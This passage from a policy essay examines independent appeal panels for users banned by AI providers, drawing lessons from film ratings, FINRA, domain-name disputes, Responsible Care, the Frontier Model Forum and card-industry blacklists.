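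The panel still has to establish whether the tester had permission, so the chair calls the retailer's head of IT, using the company's published contacts rather than a number the tester supplied. Before the call, the panel might think the tester equally likely to be honest or an attacker. If nine in ten honest testers could get such a confirmation but only one attacker in 50 could fake it, a confirmation would cut the chance that she is an attacker from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a denial would raise it to about 91 per cent. If a wrong ban would cost her $4,000 and stopping an attacker would prevent $10,000 of harm, a ban makes sense only when that chance is above 29 per cent, so it would be justified after a denial but not after a confirmation.

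The head of IT confirms the test but says it covered the website, not the warehouse system. The engineer looks through the prompts and finds one about the warehouse system. The tester had followed an error message there, and she stopped when Claude asked whether she had permission to test that system. The panel decides that she made a minor mistake that deserves a warning. It issues a binding order for Anthropic to reopen the account, restore the lost subscription time and remove the ban from her record. The panel also recommends that reviewers ask for the person who commissioned a test instead of calling a switchboard, and Anthropic has 60 days to accept that recommendation or explain why not.

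The panel publishes a paragraph about the case, without names, prompts or code. Other testers learn from it that written permission helps only within its scope, and that reviewers should ask before assuming the worst.

Anthropic could still defeat this procedure by sending an incomplete file. The panel should be able to query the account's logs itself, and a senior employee should sign a statement that nothing relevant is missing. If Anthropic sends no file, the panel could rule for the user, as the Appeals Centre does. That works for most bans but would be reckless for suspected malware, so the default there could be to reopen the account with security tasks still blocked.

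If three panel members and an advocate each spend four hours on the case at $150 an hour, it costs $2,400. Anthropic rejected or left undecided about 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Sending all of them to such a panel would cost more than $850 million, and sending 1 per cent would cost about $8.5 million. A single adjudicator could handle the many cases without secret evidence for much less. The panel would need some way to choose its 1 per cent. Choosing cases where the user has most to lose and offers a checkable fact would help people like the tester more than choosing those of greatest public interest.

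## Industry self-regulation and its record

AI companies could share the cost of an outside panel by founding an industry body to run it. Self-regulation of this kind has a long and mixed record in other industries, and four schemes show the range. American studios and cinemas rate films by age. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Panels decide disputes over web addresses that resemble trademarks under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). Under Responsible Care, chemical companies promise to improve their safety and environmental performance.

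| | Film ratings | FINRA | UDRP | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Heads of the studios' and cinemas' associations | FINRA, mostly with SEC approval | ICANN, which coordinates domain names | The chemical makers' association |
| Who applies them | A board of parents | FINRA staff and hearing panels | One or three outside panellists | Each company assesses itself |
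| Reasons given | A short phrase | A written decision | A published decision | None |
| Who hears appeals | A board drawn mostly from the industry | An internal council, then the SEC and the courts | No appeal, but either side can sue | Nobody |
| Power behind the scheme | Studios' membership rules and cinemas' bookings | Federal law | Contracts that bind every registrar | Expulsion, which the association never used |

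### Film ratings and secret raters

Film ratings are the closest of the four to an AI provider's risk classification, because they sort material by who may access it. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), a board of parents puts each film into one of five classes, from G, for all ages, to NC-17, which excludes anyone 17 or under. Some criteria are exact. A film that uses one of the harsher sexual swear words once, as an expletive, gets at least a PG-13, and a film that does so twice gets an R. The raters can make an exception by a two-thirds vote if they think most American parents would accept a PG-13. A usage policy could also pair a precise rule with a special vote for exceptions.

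Film raters may have no other ties to the entertainment industry, and each must have a child aged between 5 and 15 on joining. The association names the chair and senior raters but keeps the others' identities secret to protect them from pressure. Jezebel's *The Cops of the MPAA's Ratings Board* recalls a 2006 documentary that made the board look like a cult. The secrecy is sensible, since a studio with a lot of money at stake would certainly try to lobby a parent whose name it knew. But it also prevents film-makers from checking whether a rater has a conflict of interest or votes oddly. The association could publish each rater's voting record under a number, which would reveal unusual patterns without identifying the rater.

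The public explanation for a film's rating is a phrase such as "sexual content", which covers only the material strong enough to earn the rating and doesn't identify specific scenes. A senior rater also talks to the producer in private, and the producer can cut the film and submit it again. The chance to resubmit makes the brief public explanation more acceptable. A banned AI user has no equivalent, because they can't edit a prompt they have already sent.

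An appeal against a film rating is, up to a point, a proper hearing. The film-maker and the rating board's representative each get 15 minutes to speak and 10 to reply, and the film-maker can cite other films named three business days ahead. The appeals board consists mainly of people chosen by studios and cinema companies, though up to four unaffiliated organisations may have seats. It can change a rating only if two thirds of those voting find the rating "clearly erroneous". The press may not attend, members vote by secret ballot and the proceedings stay confidential, so later film-makers can cite the result but not the reasoning.

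The film-maker is also forbidden to mention the rating's commercial consequences, which can be serious. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2011), television advertisements for NC-17 films generally could not run before 10 p.m., and some cinemas were reluctant to show the films at all. Excluding these consequences makes sense if the only question is whether parents are getting accurate information, but it would make less sense for an account ban, where how much procedure users should get depends partly on what they lose.

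The board reviews 500 to 600 films a year and usually sees fewer than five appeals, according to the Classification and Rating Administration's *CARA Appeals Board Upholds 'R' Rating for "The 4:30 Movie"* (2024). Some appeals succeed, as the one for *Asteroid City* did in 2023. An appeal rate of about 1 per cent may mean that film-makers mostly accept their ratings, or that cutting a scene is easier than persuading two thirds of an appeals board made up of competitors.

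### FINRA and the Alpine case

FINRA gives the people it disciplines far more procedural protection. Its staff file a complaint, and a panel holds a hearing and writes a decision. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and a broker can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal appeals court. FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions. It also runs an arbitration service that brokers must take part in if a customer demands it. The arbitration service is the more useful model for banned AI users, because FINRA's disciplinary system is for its members, and the members of an AI body would be the providers.

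FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires virtually every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Expulsion from FINRA therefore amounts to expulsion from the industry (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). The brokerage firm Alpine Securities went to court when FINRA tried to expel it through an expedited procedure. Alpine relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which stops the government from handing its authority to a private body unless a public agency keeps the final say.

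On 22 November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington granted Alpine a limited injunction. According to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. FINRA's other penalties already allowed for SEC review. The blog Notice & Comment explains that the court treated expulsion differently because an expelled firm has to close its trading business, and a later victory at the SEC can't undo that.

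Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, objecting in a partial dissent that the SEC "does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications" (quoted in Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*). On this view, SEC review at the end comes too late, because a private body has already investigated and tried the firm. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in 2025. Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* concludes that FINRA's structure survives, as long as the SEC reviews an expulsion before it takes effect.

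The majority's distinction would work well for AI accounts. A provider that suspends a suspected attacker at once should still wait until any review ends before deleting the user's files or permanently closing the account. The constitutional argument would not help a banned user, because no legislature has delegated power to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Cheap decisions about domain names

FINRA's hearings are too slow and expensive for hundreds of thousands of disputes about $20 subscriptions. The UDRP, which ICANN adopted in 1999 to resolve disputes over domain names, is much cheaper. ICANN requires companies that register common domains such as .com to include the policy in their customers' contracts. A trademark owner who wants a domain must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered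 and used it in bad faith.

The holder has 20 days to answer. A panel then decides the case, almost always from documents alone. It can only cancel the registration, transfer it or leave it in place. If the holder loses, the registrar waits 10 business days before acting so that the holder has time to sue. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest provider of panels, has long charged $1,500 for a case with one panellist and up to five domains.

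WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and its main rival, Forum, together produced 8,236 decisions. At the rate of the first half of 2026, an outside panel that took 1 per cent of the appeals Anthropic rejected or left undecided would hear about 7,100 cases a year. Domain panels already work at that scale. Those cases would cost about $10.7 million a year at $1,500 each, or $17 million at the $2,400 estimated for a panel of three with an advocate.

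The low price depends on asking a narrow question. A panellist could use the same format to decide whether a website's owner authorised a security test, since a contract and a phone call would settle it, but not whether a novelist was needlessly cruel to Claude.

Critics have long said that the system favours complainants, who choose and normally pay the provider. A provider whose panellists often sided with domain holders would lose business. In 2001, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won about 83 per cent of cases with a single panellist, whom the provider picks, but only about 60 per cent of cases with three, whom both sides help to choose. Part of that gap must come from differences between the cases. Holders who never reply usually face a single panellist, and they are often plain cybersquatters, who register other people's brands to profit from them. DomainGang's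 *#WIPO press release claims all #UDRP filings are about #cybersquatting* makes the smaller complaint that WIPO once described its 50,000th filing as a "cybersquatting" case although panels had rejected thousands of such claims.

The penalties are lopsided too. A panel can find that a complainant abused the process to try to take a domain it had no right to, but it can't fine the complainant. Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, counted such findings in only 1.3 per cent of decisions in one quarter of 2025. That may show that abuse is rare, or that panellists hesitate to offend the people who bring them cases. Assigning cases at random would help, as it would with Europe's dispute bodies. Outsiders can at least investigate suspected bias, because the panels publish their decisions. Geist could not have studied the film industry's appeals in the same way.

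### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical industry founded Responsible Care in October 1989, after a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required companies to reduce pollution but not by any particular amount. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades.

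King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry, and combined the results into a score for each company.

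Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less than other companies' scores, about a ninth of the standard deviation of improvement across companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period studied. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

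There is weaker evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse than that it failed to improve them. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, to remove permanent differences between companies. The difference between members and nonmembers was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox called the finding that members improved more slowly "weakly supported".

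They argue that membership worked as a smokescreen. A company could advertise its membership to reduce some of the pressure on it and skip the expensive work, because the association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. An AI company could similarly sign a charter on fair appeals and still let its software reject appeals. The companies that endorsed the Santa Clara Principles and then mostly failed to implement them did something similar.

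Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by King, reports that the chemical industry responded to the criticism by bringing in outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. Later research by King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. This is encouraging evidence for adding checks to a weak scheme, though companies that already wanted to cut waste may also have been more willing to join.

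### Where the power comes from

FINRA is the clearest case of a private body that members have to obey, and a public agency oversees it. King and Lenox found a similar case in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one of those cases ordered a shutdown. The possibility of a shutdown gave operators good reason to take the institute's inspections seriously.

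The other two schemes show that a body can have power without close state supervision if it controls something its members need. Member studios of the Motion Picture Association must submit their films for rating, while other film-makers can release films unrated but may struggle to find cinemas. ICANN can hold registrars to the UDRP because they can't sell common domains without its accreditation. Responsible Care had no such control because a chemical company that left the association could still make and sell chemicals.

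Power makes a self-regulatory body effective but not necessarily fair. Members can ignore a body if they can survive expulsion from it, but otherwise they need protection from its mistakes, which is why the court intervened for Alpine. English judges faced the same problem with the Takeover Panel. Publishing decisions helps by letting outsiders check how a body uses its power. FINRA and the UDRP do well on this measure, while the film industry's appeals board does badly, even though film-makers depend on it heavily.

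### What AI's industry bodies do

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. Its executive director told Congress that Amazon and Meta have since joined (Meserole, 2026). Its main tasks are sharing information between companies, developing good practice and supporting safety research. It doesn't offer an appeal to users banned by its members, and it has announced no common standard for members' usage policies or their enforcement.

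Some of the Frontier Model Forum's work comes close to classification. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions guidance and test data for handling "dual-use prompts", meaning requests about biology or computer security that could serve good or bad ends. If several members tune their filters to the same guidance, their models may all refuse the same vaccine researcher. The guidance could equally prevent such refusals by listing the researcher's question as routine. Users can't tell which effect it has without seeing it.

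It is harder to establish whether members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about banned users. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about model weaknesses, dangerous capabilities and threats. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists "potential threat actors" among the threat information members may share and "threat actor profiling" among the permitted uses, so the agreement could cover the person behind a banned account. However, the Forum has not announced a shared list of such people, and it defines threats narrowly, as attempts to break into or manipulate the models themselves. That definition would exclude a spammer but include someone who repeatedly tries to trick a model out of its safeguards, and it might include a researcher who does this professionally and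 in good faith.

The agreement gained a new use in April 2026. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage. One way to copy a model is to question it through many accounts and train another model on the answers, so the companies would probably compare the accounts they have caught doing this.

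The Forum limits how recipients may use shared information, and each permitted use must serve safety or security. But its published account of the agreement describes no process for telling people that a company has named them, correcting a wrong entry or hearing an appeal. Those gaps matter much more when the information is a name, an email address or a payment card than when it is a description of a new attack.

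A stronger body may follow. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by early 2027, modelled on FINRA. Its standards would cover pre-release model testing, safety incident reporting and the qualifications of outside auditors, none of which concerns users' accounts.

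The companies first wanted federal oversight, but they planned to go ahead without it after a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the administration. Federal oversight is what makes FINRA work. Without an SEC above it, a law requiring developers to join or stated enforcement powers, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start out closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA. 李 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the founders had not settled who would have to join, and that some people in the industry feared the authority would become a barrier to smaller competitors and developers of open models.

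The authority could still help users with little extra work. Since it already plans to certify auditors, it could have them check a random sample of each member's bans and publish the error rates in a common format. Buyers could then compare providers' error rates, which they currently can't see.

### How a shared blacklist spreads a mistake

In the card industry, a shop dropped by one bank can be refused by most others. Mastercard runs a database of dropped shops called MATCH, and Visa has a similar one. When a bank that processes card payments drops a shop for fraud, serious rule-breaking or too many disputed payments, it must report the shop and its principal owners. Other banks must check the database before they accept a new shop. According to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, most processors automatically reject anyone listed, and a listing lasts five years.

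A small shop can be put on Mastercard's list without having done anything dishonest. If its bank drops it, the shop qualifies for an excessive-disputes listing when customers have disputed more than 1 per cent of its Mastercard payments in a month and those disputes total at least $5,000. Stripe gives the example of a business with 125 payments and six disputes worth $6,250. Its dispute rate is 4.8 per cent, so it would qualify, and it would stay on the list even if it later won all six disputes. Visa's threshold includes at least 1,000 disputes in a month, which a business this small would not reach.

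Only the bank that listed a shop can remove the listing, and only if the bank made a mistake or, in Mastercard's case, if the shop was listed for poor data security and has since fixed the problem. Visa does not accept appeals from shops. Paystand's *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH* warns that Mastercard does not assess whether listings are accurate. Shops therefore have to seek removal from a bank that has already dropped them and gains nothing by helping.

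Mastercard's *MATCH Pro* describes the system as an aid to each bank's "independent risk determination". It also shows how easily errors can spread, since new entries reach every bank in real time and a search returns names that merely sound alike. Mastercard also alerts a bank if a shop it has already looked up is later added to the list.

A similar list for AI accounts would spread each provider's mistakes to the others. Suppose that each of five providers bans one innocent user in 1,000 every year, and that their mistakes are unrelated. An innocent user with an account at all five would almost never lose every account in the same year. If each provider automatically copied the others' bans, one mistake would close all five accounts, and the chance of losing them all in a given year would rise to about 1 in 200. In practice, similar classifiers make similar mistakes, so a few people would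 lose several accounts even without a list.

Each mistake would also do more harm, because the user could no longer switch to a comparable provider. In the earlier example, a single provider had to be 80 per cent sure before banning a suspected spammer. Suppose a shared ban prevents $500 of harm across five providers if the user is a spammer, but costs the user $4,000 if they are innocent. The providers should then be about 89 per cent sure before imposing it.

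A shared office's payment card linked the freelance security tester to a ransomware author. If Anthropic had sent the card's details to OpenAI and Google, both might have closed her accounts before the panel cleared her, along with the accounts of everyone else in the building who had used the card. She would then have had to appeal to each company separately, and neither could have explained its decision without asking Anthropic.

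American law already deals with a similar problem in credit reports. A credit bureau must normally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days and delete what it can't verify. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must tell them which bureau supplied it. The same duties would fix the worst feature of the card lists, because the people who run a list would have to check disputed entries themselves instead of sending everyone back to the company that made the entry.

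AI providers would need further limits. They should usually share descriptions of an attack, such as a piece of malware's digital fingerprint, and name people only for serious conduct that a human reviewer has confirmed. They should not list a user until the user has lost an appeal or missed the deadline to file one, except in emergencies, when the entry could be labeled "provisional" and expire after two weeks. A company that receives a name should review the account and ban the user only on its own evidence. If the company that listed the user reverses its ban, everyone who saw the entry should automatically receive the correction, just as Mastercard already sends automatic alerts about new listings.

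Competition law supports the same conclusion. An agreement between rivals to refuse the same customer can be an illegal boycott, but companies run less risk if they exchange warnings and then decide separately. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. A shared warning that each company checks would be easier to defend than a list that automatically shuts someone out of the whole market.
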